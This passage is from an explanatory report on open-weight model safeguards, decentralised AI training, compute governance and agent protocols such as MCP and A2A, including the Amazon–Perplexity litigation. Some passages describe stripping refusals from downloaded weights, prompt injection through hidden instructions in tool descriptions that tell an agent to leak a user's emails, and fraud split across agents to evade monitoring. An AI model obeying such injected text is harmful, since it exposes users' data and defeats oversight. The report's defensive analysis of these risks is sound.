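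The window is also shorter for defenders who can't get the closed model at the start. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its chosen partners first, and a small hospital was unlikely to be among them. Those partners then lost access in the June suspension, and on 26 June the government agreed to restore it only to some American organisations. Nineteen days is about a sixth of a four-month window. If open models catch up on schedule, an order that keeps a powerful model from everyone for a few weeks may delay defenders more than attackers.

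### Safeguards meant to last

Most open-weight models come with some safeguards. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose, the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail after the weights are downloaded.

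A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the filtered models further on biological texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which add safeguards to a finished model. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

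The filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering helps most when the information is hard to find. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. Cybersecurity would be harder to filter than biology, because removing all information about software flaws would make a model worse at programming.

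Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove their safeguards and measured how dangerous the result could be, rather than trying to make the safeguards permanent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss was trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks and practice on hacking competitions for the cyber tasks. The result was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

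This test measures marginal risk directly, and any developer could run one before a release. Its main limitation is that OpenAI could only use the methods of 2025, while people will be able to apply better methods to the same weights for years. The baseline will also rise during those years, so a release that adds some risk on its first day may add almost none once stronger models are available.

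### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets fewer requirements for developers of open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

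The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computing work. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Protecting weights against theft achieves little when anyone may download them, and the developer has few ways to reduce a risk it discovers after release.

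The threshold also seems poorly placed for these models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and gives figures between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four are below the threshold, while GPT-5, at a more speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵, is well above it. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but the weights may already be widely copied by the time it decides.

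Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission or restricts use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign separate agreements and products above certain sizes to carry branding, so K3 would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes far less, so whoever removes them would usually escape these duties.

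The United States relies mainly on voluntary measures. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to publish to the developer. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary 30-day government review of the most advanced models, according to CBS News. Such a review is most useful to developers that plan to publish their weights, since they can't correct a mistake after release. But the leading open-weight developers are in China and have little reason to take part.

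Export controls would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because American export rules have generally exempted technology that its owner has already made public. The government could stop Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept control of it, but the rules might not have covered a published model of equal ability. If governments use their strongest powers only against developers who can withdraw their models, developers have a reason to give up that ability.

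### Releasing in stages

A developer can serve a model itself before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November, after watching for misuse. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attempted cyberattacks, and Moonshot then went ahead with the release.

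Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A commercial developer delaying a release on safety grounds is a welcome precedent. But stronger refusals will do little good if users can remove them, and two weeks is short when many organisations need months to update their systems. The delay would be more useful if defenders could use the model in the meantime, and if the developer said beforehand which test results would make it keep the weights private.

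A developer can change its mind about releasing a model's weights only before they are public. After that, safety depends on everyone who has a copy, as in the example of the ten laboratories and the virus recipe.

### Nvidia and the shelf where the models sit

Developers still need somewhere to put the weights, and many use Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. CAISI got GLM-5.2 there. In September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run large AI models, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web.

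Like the operator of an app store, the owner of such a site can refuse to host a model, require users to identify themselves before they download it, record who took a copy, and remove it later. Anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere, but removal makes the model harder for casual users to find. Removing a dangerous model in the first hours after release, before many people have a copy, may be the closest thing to withdrawing it.

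Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who run their own models need chips. It has less reason to treat everyone equally. It could, for instance, give more prominence to models and software that run best on its own chips. A developer who had tuned a model for a rival's chips might then lose users without being banned. The American government would also have one large company to press if it wanted Chinese models removed.

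Nvidia keeps all these powers even if it promises to stay open and never breaks that promise. It could limit them by publishing its rules for removing models and letting an outside body hear appeals. Developers can protect themselves more simply by posting their weights on several independent sites, though each extra site makes a dangerous model harder to remove in those first few hours.

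## Training over the internet: when computing power is not in one place

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so some researchers would rather control the computing power, or compute, that a developer needs to produce them. Most of their proposals assume that this compute sits in a few large data centres. Since 2024, however, several groups have trained language models over the internet, on machines in different countries with different owners. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which promotes a method of this kind, presents it as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute easy to govern. These developers see that bottleneck as the obstacle that keeps AI in the hands of large firms.

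### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual argument for regulating AI through computing power. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and a regulator can count. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in a building that uses enough electricity to be hard to overlook. Few companies can design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms.

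Under one proposal, chip makers and resellers would report every transfer to an international registry. Under another, cloud companies, which rent out chips, would verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs. A risky training run could also require the consent of several parties. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

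Sastry and colleagues warn that such measures could expose trade secrets, help oppressive governments and concentrate power. They would therefore exempt small-scale computing and use these controls only for dangers that justify acting in advance. The exemption protects people's own computers from surveillance, but it relies on the assumption that small computers can't be combined to match a very large one.

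### How a compute threshold works

Engineers estimate the compute used in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

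The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk in terms of training compute. This is convenient because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

The threshold applies to the total computation used in a training run, wherever the chips are. A company that spreads a run over ten sites has the same duties as one that uses a single site. If the ten sites have ten owners, though, it is harder to notice that the run has crossed the threshold and to decide who is responsible for it.

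### Why training normally needs one site

A developer with thousands of chips usually divides them into groups and gives each group a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how it would adjust the parameters. The groups then average their adjustments, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips may need to update one another several times a second.

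If the model has 10 billion parameters and each adjustment takes 2 bytes, every group has to send 20 GB at each step. The fastest links in a data centre, at 3.2 terabits a second, can carry that in a twentieth of a second, but an internet connection of 500 megabits a second needs more than five minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

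### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe the method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
3. Each site compares its parameters with those it started from and sends the differences to the others.
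4. The sites average the differences, update the shared model and begin another round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 10. After 500 steps it is 10.4 at one site and 10.2 at another. The average change is 0.3, so the shared value becomes roughly 10.3. The full method also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better in the researchers' tests.

Each site still sends 20 GB per exchange, but exchanging only once every 500 steps reduces the average to 40 MB a step. If those 500 steps take three hours, a five-minute exchange adds about 3% to the training time.

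The disadvantage is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. In the main experiment, with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo still predicted text slightly better than ordinary training with the same amount of computation and data. But the largest model that Douillard and colleagues tried had only 400 million parameters. Epoch AI cites later tests in which moving from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held at 10,000 sites, which nobody has tried, they would need about six times as much compute as a single site for the same result.

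### The public runs

In autumn 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals contributed machines on three continents, with up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips in use at once. The machines trained independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges of data. Compressing each number to one byte reduced each exchange to 10 GB, an average of 100 MB a step. The chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing when all the machines were in the United States, and 83 per cent when they were on three continents.

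Prime Intellect chose who could take part in that run, but Covenant AI let anyone with suitable chips join its own, which used a network called Templar (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The model has 72 billion parameters, so a full set of changes at 4 bytes each would fill 288 GB. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in compressed form, and saved the rest for later rounds, which reduced each participant's update to about 2 GB. In the setup the researchers timed, the chips trained for 20 minutes and then waited 70 seconds for the exchange.

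The table compares these models, and one from another start-up, Nous Research, with two trained in conventional data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores about 25 per cent. The scores come from Covenant's own tests, and the compute figures from the rule of six.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved partners | 10 billion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
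| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet, approved partners | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier internet-trained models, and it roughly matches Llama 2 with less compute. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for such differences, so we can't tell from it how much training over the internet reduced performance. Still, Covenant-72B shows that a group of strangers can train a respectable model of this size.

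The run was "open to anyone" only in a limited sense, because each participant had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rules out almost every home computer. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but on average only about 17 contributed to each update.

Other groups have let less powerful machines take part. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an open network that further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Separate machines can produce the attempts with little communication, and more than 800 took part, according to Epoch AI. Outside tests suggested that the resulting model was worse than the original, though Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause.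 In June 2026 another start-up, Pluralis, ran a training experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips of different kinds, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). Pluralis divides a model among machines, so no single machine has to hold all of it.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a run's size, because compute also depends on the amount of training text.

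The companies most committed to internet training still use data centres for some of their main models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in one place. Nous Research built Hermes 4 by further training existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on 192 B200 chips with conventional methods (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). Covenant's worldwide network had an average of 24.4 active participants at a time. At eight chips each, that makes about 195 chips, roughly the number Nous used to adapt existing models.

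### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It measured Templar's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre could achieve.

Internet training had grown faster, though, at about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, by Epoch's calculation. Epoch's main uncertainty is how much computing power the networks can gather. It considers two precedents for how far they could grow:

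- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The computers that maintain Bitcoin, together with their buildings and equipment, are worth about $30 billion. That sum would buy an AI data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

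Epoch infers that the fast growth could last three to six years, but concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B is consistent with that conclusion. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months before Covenant's report appeared. This is growth of roughly five times a year, which would only keep pace with the leading models. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the faster rate may be hard to sustain.

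Pooled training runs are much closer to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount. A successor would reach the threshold in about two years if compute grew fivefold each year, or in one year if it grew twentyfold. EU regulators may therefore have to deal with a pooled run long before such a run produces one of the world's best models.

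### Who could inspect or stop a run

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips without a central coordinator. Regulators can treat distributed training much like training at a single site, because one organisation is still responsible for it.

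No group had achieved fully decentralised training when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the Covenant run still had central parts. A validator, a program that scores each participant's update, picked at most 20 updates for each round. Participants exchanged those updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant's team also chose the model's design and training text and changed the settings during the run. In Szeląg and colleagues' terms, the run decentralised the supply of chips but not the authority to combine updates. Whoever controlled the validator could have stopped the run or excluded any participant, and Cloudflare could at least have interrupted it.

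These runs are also easier to inspect than most. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and both teams published unfinished versions of their models along with the final one. A government institute could have tested those versions for dangerous abilities as training progressed. To do the same inside a private company, it would need permission or legal powers. But because the teams published the weights during training, they could not then withhold a version that turned out to be dangerous.

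Some developers want to remove the coordinator. Machines would join without anyone's approval, check one another's work and replace machines that failed. Kryś and colleagues warn that there might then be no obvious party for a government to order to stop. The government would then have to rely on the other controls.

Data centres are one place where regulators could oversee distributed training. INTELLECT-1 used up to eight of them, and a participant with a rack of B200s will probably keep it in one too. The company that runs the building can identify its customer and end the contract. However, it sees only its own part of a run, so regulators would need several companies to share what they know. Kryś and colleagues thought work on checking customers and monitoring workloads was progressing too slowly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends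 tracking chips, using forensic accounting and whistleblowing to guard against evasion, and setting thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its compute.

DiLoCo weakens controls on the chips themselves less, because it reduces communication between sites but not the computation required. A country that can't buy advanced chips gains little from a better way to link them. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful.

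The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller is more sceptical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises his view that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it through compute would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper acknowledges that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

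Mueller's argument doesn't fit the Covenant run well, because the participants needed the kind of chip that a registry would track. It fits Pluralis's experiment better. If gaming computers could together train a powerful model, Sastry and colleagues' exemption for small-scale computing would cover that model too, and removing the exemption would mean monitoring millions of households. But a model of 8 billion parameters is far less powerful than one that would require regulators to make that choice.

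Hosting companies can refuse to run the finished model, as they can with any open-weight model, but someone with enough machines of their own can still run it.

### What pooled computing gives the public

Jaghouar and colleagues argue that a few companies and states are coming to control AI because leading models cost so much to train, which increases the risk that someone will capture or misuse the technology. Open-source developers have lacked the compute to compete, but they could get it by pooling computers. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to a network using more than 10 gigawatts of power in 12 years because it paid people to take part. In Fair Observer, Jake Brukhman goes further and claims that every major objection to decentralised training, including cost and scale, has been answered.

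The measurements support Brukhman on feasibility but not on scale. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025). That is about 140 times as many as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak. On cost, Brukhman observes that a network can use devices people have already paid for. But their owners still pay for electricity, and Epoch's figures suggest that a very large network would need several times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result.

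Large companies can also use any technique that makes internet training cheaper, and one of them, Google DeepMind, developed DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would help it use more power than a single local supply can provide. The same methods could therefore strengthen the firms that pooling computing power is supposed to challenge.

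Supplying chips doesn't necessarily give people a say in how a model is developed. Covenant's participants earned rewards through Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Templar ran, but Covenant's team made the main decisions about the model. Covenant later left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralisation theatre" and said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than the public believed. Covenant also said that Bittensor had suspended its payments and removed its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If they are true, one person could put heavy pressure on a project that advertised its freedom from central control. Bittensor's token fell by about 18 per cent after Covenant announced its departure. Such a fall is a problem for any network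 that relies on its token's value to attract participants.

For now, the open-weight models that companies publish are a better alternative for the public than pooled training. Moonshot used about 12 times as much compute for Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, as Covenant used for its model. Pooled training would matter much more if companies like Moonshot stopped publishing their weights. It might also produce models that those companies can't, because hospitals and other organisations could contribute to training without handing over their private data.

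A pooled network could also keep training during a pause agreed by the large developers. At its present size, it would take years to overtake them, so this is a weak reason to suppress it today. It would be better to decide, before a run approaches 10²⁵ FLOP, who must test the model and who has the authority to stop training. Covenant's team could have done both, but a network without a coordinator would have to assign these roles before training started.

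## AI agents: open protocols and the right to refuse a connection

A language model can only produce text until somebody connects it to other software. An AI agent uses such connections to act for a user, for example by finding a flight and paying for it. The maker of a phone's operating system can decide what an agent on the phone may access, but on the web an agent may deal with an airline, a bank and a hotel, none of which controls the others.

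Two open protocols now let agents and services from different companies work together without a private arrangement between each pair. Neither protocol requires anyone to accept an agent, and in November 2025 Amazon sued to keep an agent out of its online store.

### One trip, two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the standard method for this. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Suppose Farah asks her agent to get her to a wedding in Porto, and the agent uses both protocols:

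1. Discovery. Farah has connected her agent to an airline's MCP server, a program that offers the airline's functions to agents. The agent asks what tools the server has and receives a list, such as "search flights" and "book flight", with a description of each and the details it needs.
2. Permission. Farah logs in to the airline, which gives the agent a digital key to her account. Her agent may also ask her to approve each purchase.
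3. Tool call. The model chooses "book flight" and fills in the date and airports, and the agent sends the request to the server.
4. Result. The server books the seat and returns a confirmation number, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.
5. Hand-over. Farah also needs a room. Her agent looks at a fixed address on a travel company's website for an agent card, a file that describes what the company's own agent can do and how to reach it. It then asks that agent for two quiet nights near the church.

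The travel company's agent may consult hotels, a map service and a payment firm, but Farah's agent sees only what the company's agent reports back. This is deliberate, as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can cooperate without revealing their plans or tools. Companies would probably refuse to connect if they had to show competitors how their agents work, but this privacy also makes it harder to find out where something went wrong.

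Both protocols leave most safety decisions to the people who build on them. An agent's developer decides whether Farah has to confirm a €400 booking, how long to keep records, and which servers to trust. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A signature can confirm that a card comes from the travel company, but not that the company's agent is competent or honest.

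No AI company formally owns either protocol now. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects, in June 2025. The Linux Foundation said the move would ensure the protocol's long-term neutrality. That December it set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which received MCP among contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. A2A has since moved there too. But moving a protocol to a neutral owner doesn't necessarily change who makes the decisions. *MCP Foundation 2026*, an unofficial guide from mcp.directory, reports that Anthropic said the donation did not change MCP's governance model.

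### Who can see the whole chain

Safety checks can sit at several points in Farah's booking. The table assumes that her agent runs on its provider's servers.

| Where the check sits | What its operator can see | What its operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Farah's request, every tool call and every reply | Any action by her agent, or her whole account |
| Airline's tool server | Calls to the airline's own tools | A booking, or the agent's access to the airline |
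| Registry, a public catalogue of servers or agents | Who submitted an entry and what they submitted | New listings, but not connections that people already have |
| Farah's own device | What the provider chooses to show her | Actions that need her approval |
| Travel company's agent | The task it received and its own tool calls | Its own part of the task |

The agent's provider sees the most, but it cannot see what happens after the agent hands over a task. Nobody sees the whole chain, which matters when each step looks harmless. A fraudster could ask one agent for the names of a hospital's accounts staff, a second to work out their email addresses, and a third to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Each provider would see an ordinary office task. Only someone who saw all three tasks could recognise the fraud, and the fraudster has no reason to give them all to one provider.

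OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines. Its user can see far more of what it does than Farah can, since the records are on the user's own computer, and no agent provider can read her requests or shut her out. She also has to handle security herself. She must install updates, keep strangers from reaching the agent over the internet, and judge each add-on, which may gain access to everything the agent can open. If the agent sends its requests to a company's model, that company can still watch for abuse and close her account. If she runs an open-weight model on the same machine, no model company can do this, and the operators of websites and tool servers have to protect their own systems.

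Public tool servers carry a risk even before an agent uses their tools. The model reads each tool's description to choose between them, so a dishonest publisher can hide instructions there, which is a form of prompt injection. A currency converter's description might contain an instruction to include the user's recent emails in every request. A registry could reject that server if someone read the description carefully, but the publisher could submit a harmless version and change it a month later, so the check has to be repeated at every update. MCP's July 2026 update strengthened authentication, according to McCaffrey. This helps establish who is connecting to whom, but a properly identified server can still have a malicious description.

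### Amazon and the uninvited shopper

An agent can use a website without a protocol, by looking at the page and clicking as a person would. In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that works this way. The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks the Assistant to buy batteries on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

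Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow his company's AI products into its shop. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, by Judge Milan Smith (2026), the dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short text that software normally sends to identify itself when it requests a web page. A string identifying the Assistant would have enabled Amazon to block it, and Perplexity chose not to use one. Amazon sued under the main federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law.

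Perplexity argued, according to Search Engine Journal's summary, that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so a customer who may enter her own account may also send software to do it for her. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the Assistant decides what to do next under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Both comparisons are partly right, because the customer chooses the task but not each click, and she may not know which screenshots of her account leave her computer.

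Amazon also argued that the Assistant put customers' data at risk. This is a reasonable concern about any agent that can spend money from an account, but Smith found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with any that existed. The court was assessing evidence for a temporary order, so its finding doesn't show that the Assistant is safe.

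The commercial motive is easier to see. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because adverts are wasted on software that shops for people. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it was also excluding a competitor. Amazon answered that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would spoil the shopping experience. That may be true, but a customer who gets a bad deal from an agent can stop using it.

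### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued, though she had indicated that the decision was close. Perplexity had argued that a ban would deprive the public of choice and innovation. According to CyberScoop, Chesney thought the public had a greater interest in protecting computers from unauthorised access.

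On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others had filed a brief supporting Perplexity (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026), and the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

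The ruling covers only what counts as access under the hacking laws and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning also depends on which computer contacts the shop. An agent whose browser ran on its maker's servers could buy the same batteries for the same customer, but the maker's computers would contact Amazon. The difference would hardly matter to the customer, which suggests that a law against hacking is a poor way to decide whether agents may shop.

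Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law.

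At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon has yet to prove the remaining claims.

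### Agents that don't give their names

Amazon can also block an agent without going to court. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, which had itself tried to shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse voluntarily. An Amazon spokesperson said such applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app comes between a restaurant and all the app's customers, while Muse uses one customer's account at her request.

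Amazon's more specific complaints were that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An unidentified agent is still a problem for a shop's security staff, because a thief with a stolen password would also look like the customer.

Websites customarily use a file called robots.txt to list which automated visitors should stay out of which pages. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file told 99 named agents, including one of Google's shopping agents, to stay out of the entire site. Muse wasn't among them because Meta had published no name for Amazon to list. The file can't physically block agents, but it puts honest ones at a disadvantage. An agent that identifies itself can expect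 a refusal, while one that passes for a human customer may get in until the shop detects it.

Amazon's conditions of use have a different weakness. They bind the shopper, who accepted them when she opened her account, but not Meta. If Amazon enforced them strictly, it would punish its own customers for Meta's decision.

A site's right to refuse a customer's agent should probably depend on the site's size. If a small bookshop turns agents away, perhaps because it can't afford the extra traffic, its customers can easily buy the book elsewhere. A refusal by Amazon affects many more people and makes it harder for any agent to compare prices across shops. The largest sites could have a duty to admit agents that identify themselves and meet published security standards, as British banks must admit firms that the regulator has accredited. This duty would address Amazon's worry about disguised agents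 storing passwords, but not its loss of advertising.

### When the model's supplier refuses

An agent can also lose its connection to the model behind it. Cursor, a programming tool whose AI agents write and edit code, has offered models from several companies. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

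Programmers could use the eleven weeks' notice to test another model or move to another tool, and it was far more notice than Anthropic's customers had when Fable 5 disappeared. But many of them had presumably chosen Cursor partly because it did not tie them to one company's models. They had done nothing wrong, and they lost access because Cursor's ownership changed. An open protocol would not have helped, because it only specifies how two systems communicate once both companies are willing.

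OpenAI has a better case for refusing than Amazon does. A company that sells its models through a competitor's product may reveal to that competitor how customers use them, and Cursor can offer other models. The case would be weaker if only OpenAI's models were good enough for the work. As with Amazon, the harm depends on how easily the people who lose the connection can do without it.

### Oversight without a single operator

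If nobody sees the whole chain of actions, one response is to route all agents through a single company that can see it all. That company would have the power over everyone's agents that Google has over assistants on Android. Several other proposals would divide up the oversight, though each still needs some central authority.

Agent identifiers are credentials that tell a website who runs an agent. They could include a temporary number for the user, so that a court could trace her after a fraud but shops couldn't follow her from site to site. A2A's signed cards already do part of this for agents that offer services. Somebody has to issue the credentials and revoke them when agents misbehave, and websites have to agree on which issuers to trust. On the web, a few browser makers largely decide whose security certificates count, and a small group could easily gain similar control over agent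 identifiers. Asking agents to identify themselves also achieves little if sites then refuse them all, so a duty to carry an identifier would work better alongside some protection against blanket refusals.

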